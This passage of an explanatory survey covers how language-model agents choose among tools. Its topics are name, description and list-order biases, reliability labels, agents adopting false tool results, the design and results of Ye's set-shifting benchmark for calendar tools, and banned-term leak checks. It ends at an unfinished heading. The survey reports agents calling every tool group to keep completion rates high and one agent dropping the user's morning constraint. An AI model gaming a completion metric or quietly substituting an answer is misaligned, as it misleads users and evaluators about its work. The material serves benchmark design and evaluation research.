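To find out what drives these choices, the same researchers replaced parts of the text with random strings. They measured how far the choices moved using the same distance as before, but from the model's original choices instead of an even split. Gemini's choices moved most when names, descriptions and parameter text were all random. Randomising just the descriptions and parameter text moved them by 0.450, and randomising only the most popular tool's description moved them by 0.419. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools moved them by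 0.338. Changing only the names had smaller and less consistent effects.

Random text did not make the choices more even. With descriptions and parameter text scrambled, Gemini's distance from an even split was about 0.42 to 0.43, compared with 0.365 in the main results. The models still had preferences when there was almost nothing in the text to base them on, so a designer who scrambles a whole benchmark can't assume that the agent will choose evenly.

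Blankenstein and colleagues also tested whether seven measurable features could predict how often a model picked each of the 50 tools. The best predictor was how closely the tool's description matched the requests in meaning. For the description of the specific function, the correlation with selection was 0.41 for Qwen, 0.33 for Gemini and 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, the last too small to distinguish from zero. Similarity therefore accounts for about 17% of the variation in Qwen's choices and 11% in Gemini's. All seven features together explained less than 40% of the variation for any model.

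Similarity to the user's wording is therefore a weak guide to which tool a model will pick, but it deserves particular attention in a long session because it changes from one request to the next, unlike a description's length and readability. Such a change would cause the leak in the scheduling assistant, where the word "window" in a request matches `slot_window_lookup`.

Promotional words, another of the seven features, predicted very little, even though praise had effects in the edited descriptions. A correlation across 50 tools could easily miss an effect that shows up in controlled edits, because real descriptions differ in many ways at once and few are likely to contain anything as blunt as an order to call the tool whenever possible.

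The two kinds of study also seem to disagree about parameters, the inputs that a tool accepts. In *BiasBusters*, scrambling the parameter text alone had the least effect of any change. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP* reports that parameters had the largest and most consistent effect of the four kinds of text it varied, while tool names rarely mattered. The results probably differ because *BiasBusters* scrambled the explanations of the parameters, while the later study changed the parameters' names and grouping.

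Those later tests ran in August and September 2026 on GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. In one, two email tools differed only in the name of the recipient field. When the field was `to` in one tool and `recipient_id` in the other, the tool with `recipient_id` got 1% to 10% of the calls, depending on the model. Renaming `recipient_id` to `receiver` raised that tool's share to between 35% and 51%. The requests gave email addresses and never contained the word "receiver", so simple word matching can't explain the difference. More likely, `recipient_id` suggested that the tool required an internal identifier that the model didn't have.

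The user's phrasing also affected tool choice. When a request named a code repository and its owner separately, all five models preferred a tool with a separate field for each. When the request combined them in one path, the preference weakened in every model, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to the tool with a single field.

For the calendar tools, it is safest to give every group the same inputs under the same names. If group A took `participants` and group B took `participant_ids`, an agent asked to find a slot for Hiroshi and Lena might avoid B without having seen it fail.

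Some tool preferences come from a model's training rather than from the wording of prompts or descriptions. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of prose full of mentions of one language-detection tool. The tool's share of the model's choices among five such tools rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, although the prompts and descriptions stayed the same. It never became the favourite, so exposure in training explains only part of the bias. Still, if a benchmark uses the names of well-known services, its results will also reflect whatever models learned about those services in training, and a reviewer can't see this by reading the descriptions.

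### Order when no tool stands out

When two tools are identical, position alone can determine which one a model calls. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two copies of a tool with the same description, and it correctly called the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. That ratio of about 6 to 1 is close to the effect of their strongest single edit. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly called the second copy.

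In the *BiasBusters* clusters, a model usually either favored one tool wherever it appeared in the list or relied heavily on list order. The researchers infer that models turn to position when no tool clearly dominates. This is plausible, but some of the pattern comes from how they measured bias. When the list is rotated, a model that always picks the same tool must pick every position equally often, so a very strong tool bias rules out measured position bias.

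Wang's experiment avoids this difficulty by varying how much the model can use the text to choose between tools. With identical listings, nano picked the first-listed tool 72 points more often than the second. With equivalent listings that contained no praise, the gap was 47 points. When one tool covered the wrong region or language, the gap was zero. Mini's gap was about as large with equivalent listings (78 points) as with identical ones (72), so small differences in wording did not reduce it.

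The newer metadata study found the same thing in a task with two tools for placing an order. When only the server names or tool names differed, all five models picked the first tool in 92% to 100% of trials. When one tool took separate inputs and the other took them in a single object, GPT-5.4 mini picked the tool with separate inputs in 97% of trials, and position hardly mattered.

Writing equally plain descriptions for three calendar groups removes a preference based on wording, but it also removes differences that could outweigh the effect of position. The order of the list may then determine more of the first calls.

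The position effect can change direction, so a designer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed advantage for the first position. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings in only 21% of Wang's trials. In the order-placing task, the same model picked the first tool every time unless the parameters differed. The two experiments differed in task, descriptions and settings, and it isn't clear which difference reversed the preference.

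None of these experiments let a model see a tool fail, so they measure only what it does before it has any evidence. They show how an agent might make its first call or choose where to look after a failure, but not whether it would keep calling a broken tool because of an attractive description. One result suggests it might not. When an email request asked for a copy to a second recipient and only one tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool, even when it was listed second. A failed call is also strong evidence against a tool, though it comes from experience rather than from the text.

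A preference lowers the target share even for an agent that drops a tool after one failure. In the scheduling example, wasting one call on C before trying B lowered the share by about 0.08 over ten requests. The drop is larger when periods are short. With only three requests between shifts, the share falls by 0.15, from 3/4 to 3/5.

### What labels do when they state reliability

A description can also state how reliable a tool is. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested such labels most directly in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, where agents see the tools' results, some of them false. They gave 14 models a web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. For each tool, they took a correct result and changed only the content that mattered for the answer. For example, when a question was about the German chancellor, an altered search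 result named Olaf Scholz, who had already left office.

The main measure is the *adoption rate*, the share of runs in which the agent puts the false content in its final answer, counting only runs in which that content reached it. With plausible false content, the rate averaged 68.0% for web search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for code. Even on questions that the models could answer correctly without searching, they adopted 56.4% of the false search results. Most of the 14 models were small or cheaper ones, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 also had adoption rates between 49% and 59% on a subset of 90 questions.

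These rates are a good reason to make failures explicit in a benchmark that measures learning. If a broken calendar tool returned plausible but wrong slots, many agents would accept them and have no reason to try another group. A low score could then mean that the agent was bad at spotting errors, bad at learning from them, or both.

To test labels, Yang and colleagues added a reliability rating or a source to the altered search results and told six of the models to take the label into account. Compared with no label on the same questions, a "low" rating reduced adoption by 4.0 points, while a "high" rating made no clear difference. Adoption was 4.4 points lower under "low" than under "high", and it was lower for every model. Average adoption under "low" was still 70.3%.

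Naming a source reduced adoption by 1.7 to 3.0 points, but only the largest drop, for X, remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Reuters lowered adoption by 1.8 points and Reddit by 2.2, which would be surprising if the models were judging each source's trustworthiness. The instruction to consider the source may have made them slightly more careful regardless of the label. Comparing "high" with "low" avoids this problem because both conditions used the same instruction. Without the instruction, no label had a detectable effect on average adoption.

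The effect of about 4 points may understate the harm a stray reliability label could do in a benchmark, because these agents had no better-rated tool to turn to. They could only search again, rely on what they already knew, or accept the result. Labels have shifted choices more when they distinguished between rival tools.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested descriptions that stated how much access each tool had and what it cost. These descriptions made agents less likely to pick a tool with more access than the task needed. The rate fell by 19.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4%, by 12.9 points for DeepSeek-v3.2, and by 3.3 points for GPT-5.2, from only 5.7%. In Wang's exploratory runs, marking a tool "Sponsored" cut its share of choices by 26 to 34 points in four of five models.

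These labels concerned access and advertising, so they give only a rough idea of how a label for working tools would affect a score. An agent that learned nothing and picked among the three calendar groups at random on every call would have an expected target share of 0.33. If a label followed the working group and raised the chance of calling it by 19 percentage points, that share would rise to about 0.52.

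## How an environment conceals the reliable option

Names, descriptions and list order all affect which tool a model calls first, so a designer who wants to hide the working tools has to keep all three from correlating with which tools work. Ye's set-shifting test is the most fully documented attempt to do this. The scheduling assistant with its three groups of calendar tools is a simplified version of Ye's main environment. The test first came out in July 2026 with results for two open-weight models. The results below come from an August 2026 version that added proprietary models.

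### Fifteen tools for one job

If only one tool could find a meeting slot, an agent could tell from the request which tool to use. Ye's scheduling environment therefore has 15 slot-finding tools, in three groups of five, and any of them can handle any request. Two other environments follow the same plan. The one for diagnosing faults in running software has four groups of five tools, and the one for cloud storage has five groups of two.

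Each group comes with a skill, a text file that explains when and how to use its tools. The harness loads all the skills together, so no group stands out by being the only one with instructions. Each file lists its group's five tools, so an agent can see which tools belong together. Ye's statement that group membership never enters the agent's context can therefore only be true of the label that marks a group as working. The agent has to learn from experience that the tools in a group also fail together.

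All 15 tools take the same inputs: a list of participants, a date range and an optional duration in minutes. This removes differences in inputs, which had the largest effect on tool choice in the metadata experiments of August and September 2026.

Successful calls also return the same fields regardless of group. Otherwise, an agent might favour group A because an earlier result from that group included more detail about the meeting room. The agent would form this preference by using the tools, so a reviewer who read only the tool descriptions would miss it.

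Only names and descriptions still differ between the groups. Ye keeps them plain and parallel, and scans them for words that favour one group. The name of Ye's example skill file, `coordination-toolset-1`, may still contain a small hint. The file belongs to group A, which is the first reliable group in every run. If B's file has the number 2 and C's the number 3, the numbers follow the order in which the groups first become reliable. An agent would still need a failed call before it left A, but it could then choose the next group by number. Shuffling the numbers between runs would remove the hint.

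### What a failed call tells the agent

A short program decides whether each tool call succeeds, using two lists it receives before each user turn. One contains the slot-finding tools that currently work. The other contains tools the agent may not use on that turn because they would change something outside the session, for example by sending an email. The program fails any call to a forbidden tool and any call to a slot-finding tool that isn't on the working list. All other calls succeed.

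A fixed rule makes this decision, without a language model. Some test environments use a model to imitate tools, including ToolEmu, which *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) cites as a way to test agents on many tools cheaply. But a model given the working list might word its failures differently from one group to another, which a fixed rule can't do. The program also keeps no record of earlier calls, so calling a broken tool again never helps. The designer must keep the working list out of reach of any terminal or file tool the harness provides, or the agent could look it up.

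When the program rejects a call, it attaches the reason code `side_effect_blocked` for a forbidden tool or `not_current_best` for a slot-finding tool outside the working group. An agent that read `not_current_best` would learn that another tool was now the best and that the best tool could change, so it would know to keep looking, but not which tool to use.

Whether the agent can read the reason code depends on a function named `neutral_failure`. Ye ran the test in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness from Nous Research, where a tool returns a string that the harness adds to the conversation. By the convention in Nous Research's *Adding Tools*, the string for an error contains a message, and the model would read anything in it. Ye's program passes the reason code to `neutral_failure`, but the paper prints only the call, not the function's body.

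The rest of the paper suggests that the code stays hidden. Ye describes the result of a failed call as a bare indicator. The reasoning logged for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 records that its tools "returned false", and no agent's logged reasoning mentions a current best tool. Anyone who reuses the design can find out by saving the exact string the model receives and searching it for the code.

Returning only "false" when a call fails prevents error messages from giving away the answer, but it can also confuse the agent. In one recorded turn, the user wants a 75-minute slot on a Tuesday morning, and C has just replaced B as the group of tools that works. MiMo makes eight calls to tools in A and B, all of which fail. It concludes that nobody is free that morning and drafts an email asking for other days. MiMo took "false" as an answer about the calendar, and an agent that reads it this way has no reason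 to try a third group. Ye later gave two other models clearer failure messages, with almost no change in accuracy, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain their mistakes, though it may well explain some of MiMo's.

The support tools that always work cause a different problem, because an agent can use them to reach the same answer without finding the reliable option. On that same turn, the support tool that compares time zones also returned free afternoon slots. In another run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried two broken tools from group A, gave up on them, and used the afternoon slots to propose 1:30 pm in Room 2A. In a third run, with an added instruction to switch after failures, the same model found the working tool in group C, which also gave it 1:30 pm in Room 2A.

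The run that found the working group of tools and the run that gave up proposed the same meeting, although the user had asked for a morning meeting. Only the first run counts as completing the task, but the agent never learns its score. An agent that gets a usable slot from a support tool has little reason to search for a slot-finding tool that works. A designer could fix this by having the support tools return no slots.

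### Rotating the list

*Counterbalancing* means rotating names, positions and roles across runs so that none appears with the right answer more often than the others. Ye rotates the order of the groups between runs and shuffles the five tools within each group. The order stays fixed within a run, because changing it at the moment of a shift would be a cue.

Without rotation, group A would be listed first in every run and would also be the first group to work. An agent that started with the first option, as the models in Wang and colleagues' two-planet game nearly always did, would call A, succeed for 15 turns, and have more to unlearn when A stopped working. It would appear to learn fast and adapt slowly, partly because of the order of the list.

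Simple rotation can still help an agent that just works down the list, however. Rotating three groups gives the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so each group appears once in each position. But if the end of the list wraps round to the start, B always follows A and C always follows B. An agent that moves to the next group down after each failure will therefore go from A to B and from B to C, the order in which Ye's groups first become reliable.

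If Ye used this kind of rotation, such an agent would always guess right when a new group began to work. An agent that leaves after one failure would gain only about half a call per shift. The advantage matters more for agents that rarely explore, since their first guess may be their only one. Using all six possible orders removes the advantage, because three of them run in the opposite direction.

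### A schedule that branches

Group A works for turns 1 to 15 and group B for turns 16 to 40. Ye then saves the session and continues it on three branches. A works again on the first (a reversal), C works for the first time on the second (which Ye calls a novel shift), and B keeps working on the third (the no-shift control).

After turn 65, the two branches with a shift each split again in the same way. The working group changes back to one that has worked before, changes to a different one, or stays the same. This gives nine endpoints, three at turn 65 and six at turn 90. A string of letters names each path, so in ABCA, A worked first, then B, then C, then A again.

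At each shift, only the list inside the program changes. The system prompt, descriptions and input schemas stay the same, and the harness adds no marker to the history. This rules out leaks like the word "updated" in the earlier example.

An agent's behaviour might change after turn 40 even without a shift, because its history keeps growing and its habits may still be forming. Comparing the turns before and after the shift would mix these effects with the effect of the shift. The control avoids this because it runs for the same number of turns.

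The control has to start from the same saved session because runs of one model can differ widely. Over turns 36 to 40, 12 of DeepSeek's 16 runs made at least 80% of their calls to B. If Ye had started the controls separately, more of them might have settled on B by luck, and the difference would have looked like an effect of the shift.

Branching also saves money, because one full tree takes 265 turns, whereas nine separate sessions to the same endpoints would take 735. But the endpoints of each tree share their first 40 turns, so 16 trees provide 16 independent beginnings, not 144.

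Ye's shifts come at fixed turns, whether or not the agent has learned which group works. In the card-sorting test, by contrast, the rule changes only after a run of correct sorts (HED Task Catalog, *Wisconsin Card Sorting Task*), so anyone who faces a change has already learned a rule. All the branches line up only if the turns are fixed, but some agents then reach a shift with nothing to unlearn. By turn 40, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had settled on B in 10 of 16 runs, by the 80% standard, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and MiMo had each done so in only 2. Reluctance to leave B therefore can't be the main reason when those two models go on to make little use of C.

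### What the scores count

Ye writes the target share for the period after shift k as sₖ. This share counts only calls to the competing groups, so calls to support tools don't affect it.

*Set-shifting accuracy*, written Φ, is the product of these shares over all K periods:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

Φ is the product of the shares of calls that went to the reliable group in each period. It equals the chance that calls drawn at random, one from each period, all went to that group. On a control branch, the product includes the period in which nothing changed. Multiplying the shares penalizes an agent that never leaves A. On the path ABA, its shares are 0 and 1, so their average is 0.5 but Φ is 0.

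Completion rate has a stricter definition here than in the earlier calendar example. A turn counts as complete if the agent calls at least one tool in the reliable group, calls every support tool the request requires, and calls no forbidden tool.

An agent could call one tool from each of the three groups on every turn. One of the three calls always works, so the agent completes every task if it also handles the support tools correctly. Its target share is 1/3 in every period, so its Φ is 1/9 (about 0.11) over two periods and 1/27 (about 0.04) over three. Because the agent ignores the results of its calls, its perfect completion rate is not evidence of learning, though it would satisfy a user who paid nothing for failed calls.

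An agent that stays with a group after a success and switches after a failure wastes one or two calls at each shift, or 1.5 on average, because its first guess at the new group is right half the time. Over a 25-turn period, its target share is 25/26 or 25/27, which averages about 0.94. Over two shifts, its Φ is about 0.89.

That calculation assumes the agent abandons a whole group when one of its tools fails. An agent that didn't know the tools in a group fail together might reasonably try all five before moving on. It would waste 5 or 10 calls per shift instead of 1 or 2. Its average share would fall to about 0.77 and its Φ over two shifts to about 0.60, even though it never repeats a failed call within a turn and always finds the working group.

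### What the four models did

Ye ran 16 trees with each of the four models, using the harness's default instructions. The table shows the three endpoints at turn 65. The target share, the rate of turns with no call to the reliable group, and the completion rate cover turns 41 to 65, while Φ also includes the period after the first shift.

| Model | Path | Target share | Φ | Turns with no call to the reliable group | Completion rate |
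|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ABB (control) | 0.86 | 0.82 | 6% | 94% |
| | ABA | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25% | 75% |
| | ABC | 0.40 | 0.38 | 34% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | ABB (control) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 19% | 80% |
| | ABA | 0.74 | 0.45 | 17% | 74% |
| | ABC | 0.23 | 0.15 | 57% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | ABB (control) | 0.52 | 0.28 | 2% | 98% |
| | ABA | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0% | 100% |
| | ABC | 0.25 | 0.14 | 13% | 87% |
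| MiMo-V2.5 | ABB (control) | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0% | 100% |
| | ABA | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0% | 99% |
| | ABC | 0.17 | 0.06 | 39% | 60% |

On the paths with two real shifts, ABA and ABC, the best average Φ is 0.45, about half of what an agent would get by staying after success and switching after failure. It is also below the patient agent's 0.60. Every model had its lowest target share when C began to work.

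After that shift, Gemini and GPT-5.5 had almost the same target share, 0.23 and 0.25, but for different reasons. Gemini didn't call the reliable group, C, on 57% of turns, and it completed only 39% of tasks. GPT-5.5 skipped C on only 13% of turns and completed 87% of tasks, but it also kept calling broken groups, and on 51% of turns it called all three groups. A user of the scheduling assistant would notice Gemini's failures at once but might see only extra delay and cost from GPT-5.5.

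Ye uses *concentration* for leaving out the reliable group and *retention* for calling it alongside others. A smaller set of runs with Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that GPT-5.5's pattern isn't limited to one developer's models. In six runs where group C had newly become reliable, Claude left it out on only 1% of turns and had a target share of 0.34. When group A later worked again, Claude's target share rose to 0.97, so it could commit to one group, at least one that had worked before.

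DeepSeek's averages are misleading because many of its runs have a target share near 0 or near 1, and few are close to its average of 0.40 on ABC. In one run, it made two calls to group A on every turn from 36 to 50, although B was the working group at the start of that stretch and C at the end. The 95% interval for its Φ on ABC is therefore wide, at 0.38 ± 0.18, compared with 0.14 ± 0.03 for GPT-5.5.

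The controls show that some high scores have little to do with adapting. MiMo's target share was 0.82 after the reversal to A but only 0.40 when B went on working. A shift would not normally double an agent's accuracy, so MiMo had probably never stopped calling A. In the one run that Ye traces turn by turn, MiMo called A twice as often as B before the shift, while A was broken. When A started working again, the same habit produced a good score. DeepSeek, by contrast, did worse when there was a second shift. Its Φ fell from 0.82 without one to 0.41 with a reversal and 0.38 with a novel shift, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for either drop (p = 0.0006 and p = 0.00006).

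Models fail to adopt C partly because they are slow to find it. On the path ABCC, C keeps working for another 25 turns, which gives the models more time to find it in the same runs. Target share rose from 0.40 to 0.60 for DeepSeek, from 0.23 to 0.37 for Gemini and from 0.25 to 0.39 for GPT-5.5, but only from 0.17 to 0.20 for MiMo. Ye concludes that the length of the path matters little, which fits MiMo better than the other three. The route to a group does seem unimportant, since target shares for B at the end of ABAB and ABCB differed by at most 0.06 for any model.

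Completion rate also reflects mistakes unrelated to shifts. On the path ABAA, Gemini called the reliable group on 99% of turns but completed only 81% of tasks. On the 18% of turns where it called the reliable group but still failed, it must have skipped a support tool or called a forbidden one.

Target share is also distorted, because it counts every call equally. An agent that makes six failed calls on one bad turn loses more than an agent that makes one. Ye recalculated the scores by averaging the share within each turn, which raised every model's result by 0.10 to 0.17. DeepSeek stayed highest and MiMo lowest. Ye reports that the order didn't change, but GPT-5.5 moved from just below Gemini (0.38 against 0.42) to just above it (0.55 against 0.52), so a designer should not read much into small differences between models.

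### The same test in another harness

An agent's habits could come from the harness as much as from the model. Hermes Agent's default instructions tell the model to be "targeted and efficient" in its exploration. This favours no group but might discourage the model from searching for a new one. Running the same tasks in several harnesses is one way to check. InternLM's *WildClawBench* does this with 60 tasks and four harnesses, including Hermes Agent.

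Ye repeated the test in pi, another open-source harness, with four 60-turn runs each of DeepSeek, MiMo and GPT-5.5 on the path ABCA. Ye writes that the shifts came at the same points as in the main experiment, but that can't be right for the last shift, which came after turn 65 in the main experiment.

| Model | A works | B works | C works | A works again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
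| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.82 |

The figures are average target shares. DeepSeek had the highest share in the last period because it had mostly stayed on A throughout. It didn't call the reliable group on 72% of turns under B and 75% under C. The product of its average shares after the three shifts is about 0.04, compared with about 0.15 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 again reached C but kept calling the other groups, and it called all three on 48% of turns.

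Ye takes this as evidence that each model keeps its pattern in a new harness. That seems right for the kind of mistake, but not for how often it happens. DeepSeek still leaves out the reliable group, and GPT-5.5 still calls too many. But in Hermes Agent, DeepSeek made 86% of its calls to B over turns 36 to 40, while in pi it made only 20% of its calls to B over the whole period when B worked. The two figures cover different stretches of a session, and four runs is a small sample, but the gap is large. Someone who saw only the pi results would have concluded that DeepSeek can hardly adapt.

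By July 2026, InternLM had also added the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 to its leaderboard, so Ye's results are more useful for designing and interpreting such a test than for judging what the best agents can do.

### Is it the group's history or its name?

In all the main runs, the groups have fixed roles. A works first, B works next and for longest before the branches, and C never works before turn 41. The low scores for C could reflect this history, or the wording of C's tools could make models less likely to choose them. Rotating the list can't separate these explanations, because C's tools keep their names and descriptions wherever they appear.

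As a check, Ye reassigned the groups' roles so that a different set of tools worked first, then reran the paths up to turn 65. The check covered only GPT-5.5 and used two new role assignments, with two starting runs for each.

| Role of the reliable group | Original roles (16 runs) | New roles (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked first, then returned | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Worked most recently | 0.52 | 0.45 |
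| Had never worked | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The group that had never worked had the lowest target share under either arrangement. For GPT-5.5, history probably matters more than the wording of C's tools. The check can't rule out a smaller preference, because it pools the two new assignments and each has only two starting runs.

The question also matters least for GPT-5.5, because it tends to call every group anyway. A preference for certain names would matter more in a model that picks one group and stays there. If such an agent chooses A for its wording and never leaves, it scores a target share of 1 whenever A works and 0 otherwise, so its score depends on the schedule. An agent that switches after one failure would lose at most a call or two per shift to the same preference. Gemini left C out on 57% of turns, and Ye has no comparable check on whether Gemini would have treated another group the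 same way.

Like simple rotation, both new assignments keep the groups in the original circular order. Three groups can be assigned in six ways, and Ye tested none of the three that reverse that order. A designer could use each of the six assignments in three trees, for a total of 18 trees per model, two more than Ye ran. Every group would then have every role equally often, and no separate check would be necessary.

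Even with full counterbalancing, a lower score for C may partly reflect learning. An agent that tried C early in the session saw it fail, and might see it fail again on every attempt for 40 turns, whereas group A had once worked. Given that record, the agent could reasonably expect more from A than from C. Avoiding C becomes a mistake when A and B are both failing.

### When one failure is enough

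Ye's environment has no noise, which makes persistent mistakes easier to interpret. In the two-planet game, either planet sometimes gave a reward, so a lucky reward could lead a model to stick with a poor choice. A broken calendar tool never succeeds, so an agent that keeps calling it can't be responding to an occasional success.

A good score is harder to generalise from, because the best response to a failure depends on how often working tools fail. Suppose that the working group succeeded on 80% of calls and the others on 20%, and that a shift had a 1 in 25 chance of occurring before any given call. If a group that was working until now fails once, the probability that a shift has just happened is

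(0.04 × 0.8) ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) ≈ 0.14

If an agent switched at the first failure, the group it left would still be working about six times in seven. After three failures in a row, the probability that a shift came just before one of them is about 0.79, so switching makes sense. The rule that scores a Φ of 0.89 in Ye's test would do badly here, and an agent that seems slow to adapt in that test might do better.

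*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* describes a benchmark that combines noisy signals with changing conditions and lets researchers adjust each. Researchers could add similar noise to the calendar tools by making the working group fail on a set fraction of calls. Comparing an agent's behaviour at several failure rates would show whether it adjusts to the noise or always switches after the same number of failures.

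## Checking text with banned terms and other leak tests

A session in Ye's scheduling environment can include three skill files, the names and descriptions of 15 slot-finding tools, and 90 user messages. Any of these could contain a hint that its writer didn't notice. An automatic search for suspicious words is a natural first check because it takes little effort and gives the same result every time. But it finds only words someone thought to list, so a designer also needs tests that don't depend on a list.

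### How a banned-term check works

A *banned-term check* is an automatic scan that rejects benchmark text containing listed words or phrases. For the scheduling assistant, it could work like this:

1. The designer lists words that appear in the names of only one tool group. If each group had just the one tool named in the original example, these would include "calendar" for A, "generator" for B and "window" for C. In Ye's full set, "window" would not qualify, because group A also has a tool called `calendar_window_scan`. The designer then adds status words ("updated", "current", "backup") and comparisons ("better", "fastest", "instead").
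2. A program puts the text into a standard form. It changes capitals to lower case, splits names like `slot_window_lookup` into separate words, and reduces each word to its base form, so that "Updates" and "updating" both match "updated".
3. The program searches user messages for every term on the list. In skill files, tool descriptions and the text that tools return, it looks only for status words and comparisons, because the description of a calendar tool can hardly avoid the word "calendar".
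4. The designer deletes or rewrites any text with a match, and the program scans the new version.

The table shows the result for four invented descriptions, on the assumption that each appears only while its tool works.

| Description | Match | Does it leak? |
|---|---|---|
| "Returns free slots from the updated calendar service." | "updated" | Yes |
| "Reads the current calendar of each participant." | "current" | No, so this is a false alarm |
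| "Finds free slots through the service the office moved to this week." | None | Yes, so the check missed it |
| "Lists free slots for the given people and dates." | None | No |

In the second description, "current" refers to what is in people's diaries, not to the state of the tool. The third implies that its tool has replaced an older one, but it contains no word on the list. Adding "moved" to the list would catch it, but would also flag every harmless request about a meeting that has moved.

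A reworded description can pass a scan for banned terms and still leak the same hint. For example, if the writer changes "updated" to "refreshed" in the first description, it will pass the second scan with the hint intact.

The matching rules matter as much as the list of banned terms. *SpatialOPSD* (2026) describes a search for the words "agent", "trace" and "tool" in a model's answers. The search also matches their plurals and possessives but doesn't match longer words that contain them, so it would catch "tools" and miss "toolset". *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which generates clues to a word without naming it, goes further by looking for other forms of the word in WordNet, a lexical database.

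Whole-word patterns like the one in *SpatialOPSD* usually treat an underscore as a letter, so a search for "window" would miss `slot_window_lookup` unless the program splits the name first. Such patterns would also miss `not_current_best`, the reason code in Ye's program, even if "current" and "best" were both banned terms.

The program also has to scan the text that the model receives. In the "updated" example, the harness added the word at the shift, so a scan of the original files would have missed it. For text that should stay the same throughout a session, the designer doesn't need a list of banned terms. A program can compare the descriptions before and after each shift, character by character, and report any difference as an error.

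### What Ye's checks cover

Ye describes two automatic checks. One searches every user message for banned terms tied to a particular tool group. The other screens skill files and tool descriptions for comparative wording and "other signs of information leakage", a phrase the paper doesn't define. The paper doesn't mention scanning the text that tools return.

The paper doesn't include the list of banned terms or the matching rules. They may be in the code, but the repository it names did not open in early December 2026 and did not appear in searches. Ye also doesn't report how many texts the checks rejected, so readers can't tell how strict the checks are.

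One description that passed the check, in the environment for diagnosing software faults, is "Read the current state of the named service", followed by the provider's name. So either "current" isn't on the list of terms banned from descriptions or the check allows it in some contexts. Other text that passed presents the groups as rival providers or as parts of a whole. This framing changes how agents behave, but it doesn't reveal which group works.

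The template probably does more than the scan to keep cues out of Ye's user messages. The messages all follow one neutral pattern, in a few paraphrases, and only the people, the time window and the duration change from turn to turn. A telltale word is therefore unlikely, but the values could still leak information. If most requests for Hiroshi and Lena came while B was working, their names would hint that B was working, and no list of suspicious words would include them.

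The agents' low scores are also evidence against an obvious leak. When C first started working, the best of the four models made only 40% of its slot-finding calls to C. If the text had plainly pointed to C, at least one model would probably have used the hint. The text could still contain a faint cue, or one that only some models detected.

### Published lists in use

*MetaShare* (2026) gives an unusually complete example of a banned-term check. In the MetaShare system, AI agents improve their own code over many generations. A language model called the auditor reviews past changes and suggests new kinds of change. The auditor must not learn what tasks the agents face, because its suggestions could then pass that information on.

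The list of banned terms contains ten names of benchmarks and related projects, 26 names of programming languages and the names of 60 tasks from Polyglot, a coding benchmark. It also contains eight patterns, which cover text such as ratios like "4/10" and file endings like ".py". Before the auditor reads anything, the program replaces each match with "DOMAIN", starting with the longest terms so that replacing a short term doesn't break up a longer one. The program then checks the auditor's answer against the same list. If it finds a banned phrase, it prompts the auditor for a new version and identifies the phrase. If the new version also fails, the program discards the answer.

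The program matches whole words, so "ts", short for TypeScript, doesn't match the end of "tests". But the list also includes "go", which is both a programming language and a common English verb, so the program will flag text that only uses the verb. It may also miss "C++". If it uses the standard marker for the edge of a word, which requires a letter, digit or underscore on one side, it won't match "C++" when a space follows.

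Some Polyglot tasks have names that are ordinary words, such as "counter" and "accumulate". The check on the auditor's answers therefore bans only task names that contain a hyphen or have at least 12 characters. Without this restriction, it would have rejected harmless advice such as "generate counter-examples".

A later scan of all 34 sets of suggestions found no banned phrase, which was almost certain because the system had already discarded any answer that failed the same check. A second scan with the full list of task names is better evidence. It found only "counter" and "accumulate", both used in their ordinary senses. Even this scan matched only listed names and patterns, so it could not detect a task described in other words.

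Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) used a much broader list of banned terms in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*. They had a language model write short scenarios in which someone departs from a recommended practice in teaching, diet or caregiving, without naming the practice. Their program rejected phrases such as "failed to" and "ignored the guideline", and everyday words such as "always", "plan", "support" and "monitor".

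Strict checks can remove topics as well as hints. Six of the 42 teaching practices never produced a scenario that passed, so the benchmark doesn't cover them. The program also checked length, duplicates and other features, so the word list may not have caused all six omissions.

The list had gaps as well. One printed scenario that passed contains "supporting his bone health", although "support" is on the list. The program may have matched only the exact word, or it may have banned "support" only in another subject. The printed list also contains "facilite", presumably a misspelling of "facilitate". If the code has the same error, that entry never matches "facilitate".

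Deleting every text with a match can also distort a benchmark. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examines tasks in which an agent reads a report of a software problem and has to find the file that needs changing. A search found the file's name or path in 63 of 199 benchmark reports (31.7%) and in 57 of 199 matched comparison reports. The true rates may be higher, because the search found only exact matches. Dropping every pair in which either report leaked removed 98 of the 199 pairs. The remaining benchmark reports were much shorter than the excluded ones, at 172 words against 328. For the scheduling assistant, rewriting a leaking request is better than deleting it, because deletion might leave mostly short, simple requests.

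### Leaks without a listed word

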